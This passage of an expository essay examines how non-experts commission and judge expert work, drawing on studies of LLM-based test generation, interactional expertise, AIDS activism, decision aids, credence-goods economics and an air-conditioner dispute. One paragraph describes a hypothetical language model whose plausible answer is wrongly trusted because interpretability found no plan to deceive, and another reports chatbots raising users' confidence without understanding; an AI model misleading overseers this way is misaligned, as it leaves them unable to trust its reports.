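Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, then tried it on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each did three short tasks, and each task came with four faulty programs that a language model had written and the correct solution from a standard set of programming problems. For one task, the participant saw all five programs and had to find the correct one. For another, they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and the system removed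 the programs that conflicted with their answers. For the remaining task, they saw only the input of each test and had to supply the output.

On average, participants answered correctly 40% of the time without tests, 84% when they judged a proposed output and 64% when they supplied one. Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with either kind of test. The tests left three or four programs to choose from instead of five, so guesses would be right more often, but that could explain only a small part of the gain.

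The difference between judging an output and supplying one matters for drafts in general. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer accepted it. Half of the participants who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that some participants might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. On another task, though, every participant who saw the system's wrong outputs rejected them.

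If a user answers wrongly, the system throws away the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. They also designed the experiment so that participants clearly understood what they wanted. The experiment shows that approving examples helps people communicate a requirement they already have, but it didn't test whether examples help people who are still making up their minds. All of the participants could also read code. The uncle cannot, but he would not need to if the examples were about letters and landlords.

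Lahiri's 2026 article treats examples like these as the simplest kind of formal specification, meaning one that a computer can check. Next come general conditions that every output must meet, then full mathematical specifications that allow a proof. But for all of them, only the user can say whether the specification itself is right. Lahiri proposes two partial checks that need only examples with known correct outputs. A specification is sound if it accepts all the correct outputs, and complete if it rejects versions of them that have been altered to be wrong.

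Suppose the programmer writes that every customer on the reminder list must be due for pumping. This condition is sound, since a correct list meets it, but it is not complete, since an empty list meets it too. An app that never reminded anyone would pass. The programmer has to add that every customer who is due must be on the list. Lahiri reports that GPT-4 made the same mistake in a condition for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled the condition "strong", but an automatic check found that an empty result would always satisfy it. If experts can approve such a condition, the uncle could easily do so too. The check can catch some of these mistakes for him, provided that someone has first supplied correct examples.

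### What a draft draws attention to

Clients can react only to what they notice in a draft, and in software they mostly notice the screen. In a Joel on Software post, Spolsky describes demonstrating a large web project to a client's executives. The program was almost finished, but a designer had not yet chosen the fonts and colours, so the screens were plain black and white. The executives spent the whole meeting complaining about the appearance, which took about a day to fix, and Spolsky could not get them to think about what the program did.

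The opposite mistake may be worse. Spolsky says that non-programmers who see beautiful screens believe the program is nearly done, even if nothing behind them works yet. He advises programmers to make unfinished parts look unfinished, for instance by using scrawls in place of icons. That would show the uncle which parts of the draft to judge and which don't exist yet.

Some of Spolsky's other advice would help the client less. When managers or customers have to sign off on a project, he suggests giving them several versions of the graphic design to choose from, so that they feel important and do little damage to the schedule. He compares this to a decorator who shows clients many swatches but never discusses where the dishwasher goes, because it has to go next to the sink. Leaving such decisions to the expert saves everyone time when the expert is right. But the expert also decides which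 choices the draft leaves open, so a client who has just picked a colour may feel more in control of the project than he is.

A draft can also influence the preference it was meant to reveal. Psychologists call the pull of a starting value on later judgements anchoring, and they call a preference that forms during the choice a constructed preference. The uncle's preference for one list over another may well be constructed. The first draft he saw was a list in order of appointment, and he asked for changes to that list. If the programmer had started with a map of the day's jobs, the uncle might have asked for changes to the map and been just as sure at the end that he had got what he wanted.

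Neither the 1982 experiment nor Fakhoury's could have detected this influence, because the researchers told the participants what to build or what to look for. A sensible precaution is to show the client two quite different drafts, such as a list and a map, before the client has put effort into improving either. The programmer still influences the client by choosing both drafts, but the client can compare them.

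It would be hard to tell whether the precaution had worked. The uncle can catch a wrong number of tanks in the draft by checking it against what he already knows about the Hendersons. Lahiri describes the user's intent as existing only in the user's head, which fits the tanks. But the uncle may not have had a definite layout in mind before he saw the first draft, in which case he has nothing to compare his final choice with. He loses out if he never saw a map that would have saved his drivers an hour a day, but not if he would have been equally happy with the list or the map.

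## How much a non-expert can learn by talking with experts

Wentworth's uncle learned about the blank screen only because a driver took the draft to the right farm. He could have learned the same thing from a short explanation beforehand. Explaining takes less work than building a draft, and it can cover things that a draft would not show, such as who else can read the customer records. But he may not have the background to understand the explanation.

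### Learning physics over lunch

The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space from events such as the collision of two stars. He learned this difficult science almost entirely by talking about it. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he calls what he acquired interactional expertise, which is the ability to join in the specialists' conversation and make reasonable technical judgements. He distinguishes it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

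He needed a long time. He did eight interviews in 1972 and 14 more in 1975 and 1976. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all the physicists' conferences and workshops, and spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. By then he could talk physics with them over dinner, but he still couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

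To test his understanding, Collins took part in an imitation game, in which someone tries to pass as a member of a group. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions. Collins answered them, and so did another physicist in the field. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers without names, knowing that Collins had written one of them. Seven said they could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

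One sociologist answering seven questions is not much evidence, and the judges may have had too little information. But other imitation games support Collins's explanation. Blind people who pretend to be sighted do much better than sighted people who pretend to be blind. Collins attributes this to conversation, since blind people spend their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) concludes more generally that people who have thoroughly learned a specialist group's language are indistinguishable from its practitioners in conversation.

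In 2015, after about ten years of less contact with the field, Collins tried again with eight new questions. This time he also recruited other people to answer the questions and mark the answers. Markers scored each answer from 1 (didn't know the physics) to 4 (knew the physics), so the maximum total was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
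|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave Collins nearly as many points as they gave one another. They gave far fewer to the astronomers and astrophysicists in their own department. The best of these had attended gravitational-wave seminars over the years and read papers in the field for review committees.

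The social scientists with no connection to Collins's work gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so they could not tell the specialists from anyone else. Collins also asked two physicists from a university where few people work on gravitational waves. One did no better, giving every group between 17 and 19. The other gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19. Collins finds this puzzling and thinks it may reflect differences in style.

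Collins's knowledge had gone out of date without his noticing. One question was why a proposed detector would sit underground. He had learned that wind changes the density of the air, which alters the pull of gravity on the detector's mirrors, and he was sure that the physicists who answered differently were wrong. But researchers had since found that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

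Collins thinks a short conversation would have corrected him on any technical point of this kind, but learning whom to believe takes years. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a respectable-looking paper claiming new evidence for gravitational waves he had reported long before. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility in the field. An outsider could not have learned that from the paper. When the detectors picked up a real signal in September 2015, Collins saved 104 emails from the first two days, sent by 45 people. He knew roughly 20 of them, and reckons he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. If his experience is typical, a client who learns by conversation may be slowest to learn what he needs to know to choose an expert.

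### Activists who changed drug trials

Collins was not commissioning anything, so his tests can't show whether a client who learns more will ask for something better. American AIDS activists in the late 1980s urgently wanted something from the experts. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, describes how some activists learned enough about clinical trials, the experiments that test drugs on patients, to change how researchers ran them.

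Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he joined the protest group ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers about a foot high, understood none of it at first, and read it about ten times. Activists often started with the protocol of one particular trial, which sets out who may join and what the researchers will do. They then learned how the drug acted, the biology behind it and how the government approves drugs. They also went to scientific conferences and got help from sympathetic professionals.

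They made mistakes in front of people who could correct them. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for giving it. Richman later came to see Harrington as a sophisticated and important contributor.

The activists objected, among other things, to the rules about who could join a trial. Terry Sutton wanted to try a drug that might keep an infection from blinding him, but the researchers would not admit him because he had already taken another drug for it. They wanted participants to be as alike as possible so that differences between them would not confuse the results. The activists learned that experts already disagreed about this. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic"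 ones, which allow for the untidiness of ordinary medical practice.

That gave the activists a better argument than that the rules were unfair. They pointed out that some patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines during them, so strict rules meant to keep the data clean were making it messier. Researchers adopted several of their demands, including broader entry criteria, more varied participants and permission to take other medicines during a trial. Epstein attributes the activists' success only partly to what they had learned. They could also bring more than a thousand demonstrators to a government agency, and researchers needed their goodwill to recruit patients.

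Activists also campaigned for earlier access to drugs, and some later had doubts about what they had won. A scheme called parallel track let patients get certain unapproved drugs outside a trial. Accelerated approval, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formalised in 1992, let a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate marker, an early measurement that stands in for what patients care about. For AIDS drugs, the marker was usually the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20* recalls that the new rules seemed like a great victory.

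The first results of Concorde, a trial of the drug AZT in more than 1,700 people who had HIV but no symptoms, came out in 1993. Those who started AZT at once had a larger rise in CD4 cells than those who waited, but about the same chance of surviving three years (92% against 93%). A patient who had asked for drugs that raised CD4 counts might therefore have got them and lived no longer.

In *Access versus answers*, Harrington (1996) describes how his demands changed. Parallel track had given 16,000 people the drug ddI, and he came to think that a larger trial would have shown in six months, instead of three years, whether it helped. He also saw that a company had less reason to finish its studies once the drug was on sale. In 1994 his organisation, the Treatment Action Group, joined three others in asking the FDA not to invite an early application for saquinavir, which fewer than 300 patients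 had taken, all for less than six months.

The group then designed a trial that Abbott Laboratories agreed to run. Patients could take whichever of the older drugs they liked, and were randomly assigned to also get either Abbott's new drug, ritonavir, or a placebo. This design kept much of the freedom that activists had wanted in the 1980s, while still measuring whether patients lived longer. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS.

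Harrington is telling his own story, and scores of activists attacked his group at an FDA hearing in 1994. Saquinavir was also later found to prolong survival when taken with an older drug, so some people might have benefited from having it sooner. Epstein writes that activists who became experts tended to grow closer to the researchers' way of seeing things, which suggests that a client who learns to think like an expert may end up asking for what experts want. Others complained that these activists had lost touch with the patients they spoke for.

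### Learning just enough to choose

Most clients won't read a stack of papers ten times, but a patient decision aid takes much less effort to use. It is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options for a test or treatment, with their likely benefits and harms, and often helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. The latest review of these aids from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024). It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants.

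*The Meaning of Screening*, a 2026 paper on prenatal testing, summarises the results. People who used a decision aid scored 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. Aids that included an exercise on the patient's values also made people about 75% more likely to choose in line with those values, though the Cochrane reviewers were less certain of this than of the gain in knowledge. *Do decision aids improve clinical practice?* adds that the share of patients who felt they had played no active part in the decision fell by about 30%.

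A twelve-point gain is modest, but it seems to have been enough to help people choose. Patients don't need to know how a drug works to decide whether a smaller risk of stroke is worth a larger risk of bleeding. A match between values and choices is harder to interpret, because some patients may adjust the values they report to fit the option they already prefer.

The uncle could choose sensibly after reading something similar, such as one page on the price and drawbacks of an app that works without a signal.

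Wentworth also discusses helping non-experts by giving them a better interface. He retells a story about an aeroplane whose flap and landing gear levers looked identical and sat side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake until designers put a small rubber wheel on its lever, so the pilots didn't need to learn anything new. But Wentworth thinks this works mostly when users are only a few ideas away from understanding, and that the designer must know the field well enough to foresee their mistakes. Medical experts can do that for an operation that thousands of patients face. For the uncle's app, the programmer would have to write the page himself, and he would leave out any option that hadn't occurred to him.

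### Why explanations fail

Some facts make sense only to someone who already understands several others. Wentworth calls this a wide inferential distance. Suppose the programmer wants to explain how strangers could read the customer records. The uncle must first understand that the app gets a record by sending a request to a web address, and that anyone else can send the same request. He must also understand that a password screen on the phone doesn't stop them, so the server has to check every request.

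Each step is easy enough, but the chance of losing the thread adds up. If the uncle follows each step with probability *q*, and needs all *k* steps, the chance that he follows the whole explanation is

*q*ᵏ.

If the uncle has a 90% chance of following each step, he has a 66% chance of following four steps and a 35% chance of following ten. If the programmer checks after every step and explains it again when the uncle is lost, the chance at each step rises to 99% and the chance of following all ten rises to 90%. This assumes that the steps are independent, that the second explanation works as often as the first, and that he or the programmer notices when he is lost.

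Experts are not good at noticing what non-experts don't understand. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs while listeners tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but they recognised only 3 out of 120. The usual explanation is that tappers hear the tune in their heads and can't imagine how the taps sound without it. A programmer who has known what a server is for twenty years may similarly be unable to imagine how an explanation sounds to someone who doesn't know.

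The experiment made communication harder than it is in a real conversation, since the listeners had only the taps to go on. But they usually knew that they hadn't recognised the song. When a client wrongly believes he has understood, nobody corrects the misunderstanding. Wentworth calls it a "double illusion of transparency" when both sides wrongly believe they have understood each other.

Suppose the uncle asks whether the app backs up his records, and the programmer says that it does, every night. The programmer means that he can restore last night's copy if the server breaks down. The uncle thinks he can recover a customer's record that the office manager deleted in March. Although the question was good and the answer was true, both leave satisfied without noticing the misunderstanding.

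In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces the sort of text that would usually follow such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and reports, correctly, that it is only predicting text and isn't planning to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes that the answer can be trusted, although nothing in the process connected the answer to whether people would be happy. Wentworth expects that at least 30% of the people who want to delegate alignment research would notice this mistake, and that real mistakes would be subtler.

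People also overrate their understanding when nobody is explaining anything to them. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, for knowledge of facts, procedures or film plots. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that it arises partly because people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together.

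A client who has just had a clear explanation, with a diagram, could easily make the same mistake. Asking about an awkward case is a good way to check, as it is in an interview. The programmer can ask the uncle what the app will do if the office and a driver both change the Hendersons' record on the same afternoon. If he can't say, they both learn that he hasn't fully understood the explanation.

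### Explanations from language models

A client can ask a language model to explain something as many times as they need. But studies published in 2025 suggest that a model's explanations can increase people's confidence without increasing their understanding, though all of these studies tested models that are now old.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models with explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The overconfidence shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how sure the model was. The experiment measured people's trust in the answers but not what they learned from them.

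Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured learning more directly in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4. One was an ordinary chatbot. The other was a tutor that used instructions prepared with teachers and gave hints without giving away the answer. Students scored 48% higher in practice with the chatbot, and 127% higher with the tutor, than students who had neither. In a later exam without AI, the tutor group scored about the same as the students who had had neither, while the chatbot group scored 17% lower but did not think they had learned less.

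Gregory Kestin and colleagues got a much better result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 physics students at Harvard, and the students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The course staff had chosen what the students should learn and in what order, and had written worked solutions into the tutor's instructions so that it did not have to solve the problems itself.

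A client rarely has this advantage. The uncle would be asking about his own business, without a syllabus. His situation is closer to that of members of the public in a British trial who consulted chatbots about medical symptoms and did no better than people without chatbots. He could still use part of the method by asking the model to question him after each step.

### Time, correction and having something to judge

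Immediate correction in conversation may explain why Collins did so much better than the astronomers down the corridor, who had also been around the specialists for years. The best scorer among the astronomers had learned mostly from seminars, papers and popular articles, while Collins had spent his time talking with physicists, who could tell him at once when he was wrong. The comparison involves only four people, but Harrington's progress after his bad first lecture also fits this explanation, as does Collins's mistake about the underground detector, which he kept for as long as nobody contradicted him.

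High stakes probably help because they keep people studying. Few people would have read Lein's papers ten times out of curiosity. But patients with a serious illness also have a lot at stake, and many must decide within weeks, so for them it matters more that somebody has already listed the options.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post argues that understanding an idea is easier than coming up with it, so people can gain from experts whose work they could never have done. The AIDS activists, for example, found the pragmatic trial in an existing dispute and saw that it suited them. Harrington's group, by contrast, designed a new kind of trial, but only after years of practice.

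Even judging takes some knowledge, as the social scientists showed when they gave everyone the same marks. How much depends on what the client is judging. After half an hour's conversation, the uncle can weigh a blank screen against a higher price, because he knows his valleys and his bank balance. But if he learned the four steps about web addresses and asked what stops a stranger from sending the same request, the programmer would say that the server checks every request, and the uncle would understand the answer without knowing whether it was true.

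## Faults the client cannot see

A server that checks every request takes longer to write than one that doesn't. The uncle can't tell the difference and will pay the same for either, so a dishonest programmer could leave out the checks. Economists have studied this problem mostly among mechanics, doctors and repair shops.

### Three ways to cheat a customer

Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973. Economists already distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by looking, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by buying and trying. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists have since used the term in two ways. Some mean goods whose quality buyers never discover, such as tuna caught without harming dolphins. Others mean cases where buyers can see whether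 a problem has gone away but don't know what it took to fix it. For example, a driver knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new gearbox.

Dulleck and colleagues model the driver's version, in which a customer has a minor or serious problem and only the seller can tell which. The seller posts one price for a small repair, which fixes only a minor problem, and another for a large repair, which fixes either. If the customer accepts, the seller diagnoses the problem, does one of the repairs and charges one of the prices.

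The seller can cheat in three ways. She can overtreat, doing the large repair on a minor problem. She can undertreat, doing the small repair on a serious problem and leaving the car broken. Or she can overcharge, doing the small repair and billing for the large one.

Under a liability rule, the expert must fix the problem, so she can't do too little, but she can still fit a part the customer doesn't need or charge for work she didn't do. Under a verifiability rule, the customer can see which repair she did, so she can't charge him for a more expensive one, but he still doesn't know whether he needed that repair.

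In theory, either rule is enough. Suppose a small repair costs the seller 2 and a large one costs her 6. A working car is worth 10 to the customer, half of all problems need the large repair, and each side gets 1.6 if they make no deal. With neither rule, a selfish seller always does the small repair and charges for the large one. The customer then gets a working car half the time, which is worth 5 on average, so the most he will pay in whole numbers is 3. The seller would make a profit of 1 at that price, less than the 1.6 she gets without a deal, so she would rather not trade.

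Under liability, the mechanic does whichever repair the car needs, at an average cost of 4. She can charge 8 every time and still leave the customer better off. Under verifiability, she can charge 6 for a small repair and 10 for a large one. She earns 4 either way, so she has no reason to do the wrong repair.

### The same market with real people

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 students, who played for money over 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Everyone knew the costs. The results below come from the versions in which buyers could neither choose nor recognise their seller.

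| | Neither rule | Liability only | Verifiability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who made a deal | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Serious problems given the small repair | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
| Minor problems given the large repair | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Small repairs billed as large | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Share of the possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |

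Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. Verifiability depended on sellers setting prices that gave them the same profit on both repairs, and they did this only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which gave the seller a profit of 4 on a small repair and only 2 on a large one. Buyers who knew the costs could have worked this out, but many accepted these prices, which may look fair. Without liability, buyers earned about 1 per round, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

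Even with neither rule in force, 27% of sellers did the right repair every time, but buyers could not identify them in advance.

Shopping around and remembering sellers didn't solve the problem. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same. When buyers could choose among four sellers, prices dropped by about two points. With this choice and neither rule in place, sellers undertreated 73% of serious problems, up from 53%, although the increase wasn't statistically significant.

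The uncle is in a weaker position than these buyers. They learned after each round whether the repair had worked, while he could use an app that exposes customer records for years and still think well of the programmer. The experimenters' software also enforced liability perfectly. Outside a laboratory, a legal duty to keep records private gives him little protection until someone discovers that they are exposed.

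The model also assumes the expert always diagnoses the problem correctly. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2020) reports that when experts are unsure of the diagnosis, they provide the right service less often and people trade less, both in theory and in a laboratory. The programmer might leave the records open because he doesn't know any better, and the result for the uncle would be the same.

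### What a client gives away by talking

Real shops also take advantage of what they learn about a customer. In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter sent undercover customers to computer repair shops. There were 61 shops, all in Austria, according to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016). Every computer had the same planted fault, a bad memory module, and the customers followed the same script, except that half said they had insurance.

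The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and from billing for more time than the shops had worked. In a survey by Kerschbamer and colleagues, repair shops' main explanation for the higher bills was that insured customers worry less about the cost.

Mentioning insurance suggested to the shops that nobody would look hard at the bill, though it told them nothing about what was wrong with the computer. Interviews that bring out tacit requirements depend on the client talking freely, and a client who does may also reveal his budget, his deadline and how little he knows.

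Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may be more careful about recommending operations to people who can question them. But doctors may also turn down operations that other patients would accept, so the figure doesn't show that surgeons treat the two groups differently.

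### What a biased expert can tell a client

Even an honest expert may want something slightly different from what the client wants. A programmer who charges by the hour, for example, may sincerely prefer a more thorough job. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert with different preferences can communicate when lying carries no penalty. Economists call communication under these conditions cheap talk.

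Suppose the right amount of security work for the uncle's app is a number between 0 (none) and 1 (everything the programmer can think of), with every value equally likely. The programmer knows the number and the uncle doesn't, but the uncle decides how much to order. The uncle wants exactly the right amount. The programmer wants that amount plus a bias *b*, which the uncle knows. Each one's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the distance between the order and the amount he wants.

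Take a bias of 0.1. If the uncle believed exact figures, the programmer would add 0.1 to the truth. The uncle would learn to subtract 0.1, so the programmer would add 0.2, and so on until the figures meant nothing. The programmer can still say something vague, such as "a little" or "a lot". If the cut-off between the two is *a*, the uncle orders the average of the range he hears about, which is *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. The programmer will use the two phrases truthfully only if, right at the cut-off, he doesn't care which order he gets. That means the amount he wants there, *a* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two orders:

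*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], so *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

When the programmer's bias *b* is 0.1, he can tell the uncle only whether the right amount is above or below 0.3, so the uncle orders 0.65 or 0.15. The programmer's advice could distinguish three ranges only if his bias were below 1/12, and it would be useless if his bias were 1/4 or more.

The average squared error in the uncle's order is 0.083 if the programmer says nothing and 0.031 if he gives this advice. If the uncle lets the programmer decide, the programmer overshoots by 0.1 every time, so the squared error is 0.01. In this model, if the programmer's bias is below about 0.29, the uncle does better to hand over the decision than to take advice and then decide himself.

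Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found in *The Art of Conversation* (2004) that a longer exchange can help, even though the client has no information to contribute. With the same bias of 0.1, the programmer might first say whether the right amount is above or below 0.2. If it is below, the uncle orders 0.1. If it is above, they hold a meeting that has a 5 in 9 chance of going well. After a good meeting, the programmer says whether the amount is above or below 0.4, and the uncle orders 0.3 or 0.7. After a bad one, the uncle gives up and orders 0.6.

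The risk of a bad meeting keeps the programmer honest. If the right amount is exactly 0.2, he would like the uncle to order 0.3. Saying "above" might get him 0.3 or 0.6, so he is equally content to say "below" and get 0.1. This works only if neither of them can control how the meeting turns out. They could decide the outcome by each calling out a number at the same moment, which is all the uncle has to do.

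The average squared error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, or less than 3%. Krishna and Morgan proved that some conversation of this kind beats a single message whenever the bias is below 1/8. We can't infer much from their result about a client who brings his own knowledge to the conversation, as the uncle does when he talks about his valleys and drivers.

Both models also assume that the client knows the full list of possible answers. The uncle knows that there is a question about security, that the answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the programmer leans towards more, so he can adjust for that when he hears the programmer's advice. If it had never occurred to the uncle that strangers might read his records, the programmer could leave the subject out instead of exaggerating it or playing it down, and the uncle would have no reason to suspect anything.

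### The air conditioner with one hose

Wentworth thinks hidden faults are normal even in things people use every day. He predicts that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find faults he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. This can happen without anyone lying, because a company gains nothing by fixing a fault that doesn't affect sales. One commenter said that, in his experience, learning more about popular products had instead mostly shown him good points he had missed.

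The best-known test of Wentworth's view involved a portable air conditioner. These machines stand inside a room and pump heat out through a window. A model with two hoses draws in outside air, heats it and blows it back out. A model with one hose blows out air from the room, so warm outside air leaks into the house to replace it. In *Preregistration*, posted in April 2022, Wentworth argued that buyers feel the cool air from the front of the machine and don't blame it for the warm air coming in elsewhere. He called one-hose machines "stupidly inefficient" and said that buyers who understood the problem would pay for a second hose.

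Several people disagreed, including Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more optimistic than Wentworth about checking other people's work. Christiano reasoned that each unit of air leaving through the hose carries heat out, and each unit leaking in brings some back. The share of the cooling that this wastes is therefore

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

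If it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the machine wastes 10/50, or 20%, of its cooling. Christiano put the loss at 25–30% in typical use, so a second hose would increase the cooling by 33–43%. He also cited official efficiency ratings and a comparison by the review site Wirecutter that found little difference.

Wirecutter's test and the official rating both had weaknesses. Wirecutter measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine. The official rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions in which it was just 3°F hotter outside than inside, when leaks hardly matter. Wentworth found these problems only after his first explanation for Wirecutter's result proved wrong, and he said he had come close to changing his mind.

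He then attached a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner and hung thermometers around the room. He had predicted with about 90% confidence that the second hose would increase the difference between the outside and inside temperatures by at least half, and he thought it would probably double the difference. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* gives the measurements, and the table shows three ways to interpret them.

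| How to measure the cooling | Fan | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside minus inside temperature | Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Outside minus inside temperature | High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| The same, minus the 13.1°F difference with the machine off | Low | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | 28% |
| The same, minus the 13.1°F difference with the machine off | High | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |
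| Drop in inside temperature compared with the machine off | High | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

Both men were wrong by the measure they had agreed on beforehand, and Wentworth was further off. But the room had stayed 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, perhaps because of cooler rooms next door. Wentworth therefore compared the inside temperatures directly and concluded that the second hose roughly doubled the cooling. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the data.

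Commenters objected that he had run the machine-off test in the evening, when it was cooler outside. The middle rows of the table show the results adjusted for this. Another commenter said that a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in temperature, so none of these short tests was reliable.

Christiano kept his estimate of 25–30% after finding that he had made two mistakes that cancelled out. He had overestimated the exhaust temperature and overlooked a point about how air leaks into buildings. When someone brought up humidity, he raised the estimate to 35–40%. That implies a gain of 54–67% from a second hose, which is more than he originally predicted but well short of the doubling Wentworth claimed.

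They still disagreed about whether this was a fault. Wentworth thought buyers would obviously want a second hose, since a hose costs $20 and the machine costs $300 to $500. An engineer in the comments replied that one hose had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is colder than many people like. He added that a second hose would affect the size of the box and which other models buyers compared the machine with.

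A commenter in the Netherlands, where people may need an air conditioner for only a few days a year, found that 3 of the 694 models at a large online shop had two hoses. This fits either view, since shops would stock the same models whether buyers had considered a second hose and decided against it or had never thought about it. A more telling case is the commenter who knew about two-hose models and the physics behind them but still bought a one-hose model.

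Wentworth admitted that he had picked the example because it suited his argument, so it can't show how common such faults are. He later argued that they can't be very rare, or he wouldn't have found one. But a curious person with technical training, looking through thousands of products, could find one even if they were rare. The dispute shows how hard it would be for an ordinary buyer to settle such a question, since several well-informed people argued for two months, and one of them ran an experiment, without agreeing on the size of the effect.

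### How delegation works anyway

People build complicated things that work, which would be hard to explain if hidden faults were as damaging as Wentworth suggests. Jonathan Paulson's examples include the iPhone and aircraft. Boeing makes planes that fly even though the head of the company couldn't fully design a modern one.

Wentworth replied that most successful delegation falls under one of three exceptions. Sometimes the client could have done the work himself, as when a software manager assigns a task to a programmer. Sometimes the work only has to look good to people who can't judge it either. And sometimes the client is buying something standard, such as a simple mortgage or will.

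Paulson said the iPhone fits none of these. Wentworth answered that the person in charge needs to be able to do any single piece of the work, down to the level of standard parts, but doesn't have to do all of it. He guessed that Steve Jobs could do this and Tim Cook couldn't, and thought this was a major reason Apple had not had another product as important since. He expected Boeing's planes to be "wildly suboptimal all over the place".

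This reply is hard to test, because when a project succeeds, Wentworth can credit the boss with hidden skills or, if the boss clearly lacks them, say that the product should have been better. Even if he is right about Boeing, a plane can fall far short of the best possible design and still carry its passengers safely.

Wentworth's own explanation is more useful. He thinks non-experts delegate successfully mainly because the job is partly standardised and other experts can tell when someone is doing it badly. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least a rough idea of what should work.

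The uncle could ask the programmer to check passwords with a well-known component instead of inventing his own method. Thousands of other programmers rely on the component and some of them have examined it, while perhaps nobody else would ever look at the programmer's own method. The uncle doesn't need to understand the component to ask for it. However, the programmer can still connect it badly, and that part is unique to the uncle's app.

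DirectedEvolution, the commenter who suggested offering a bounty for the app, thinks a non-expert can delegate even unusual work if a non-expert can easily tell whether the whole project has succeeded, the client can advertise a large enough reward that people believe he will pay, and some group of experts can do the job. A vaccine is hard to develop, but an ordinary trial can show that it works. Louis XV had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but in his time there was no standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

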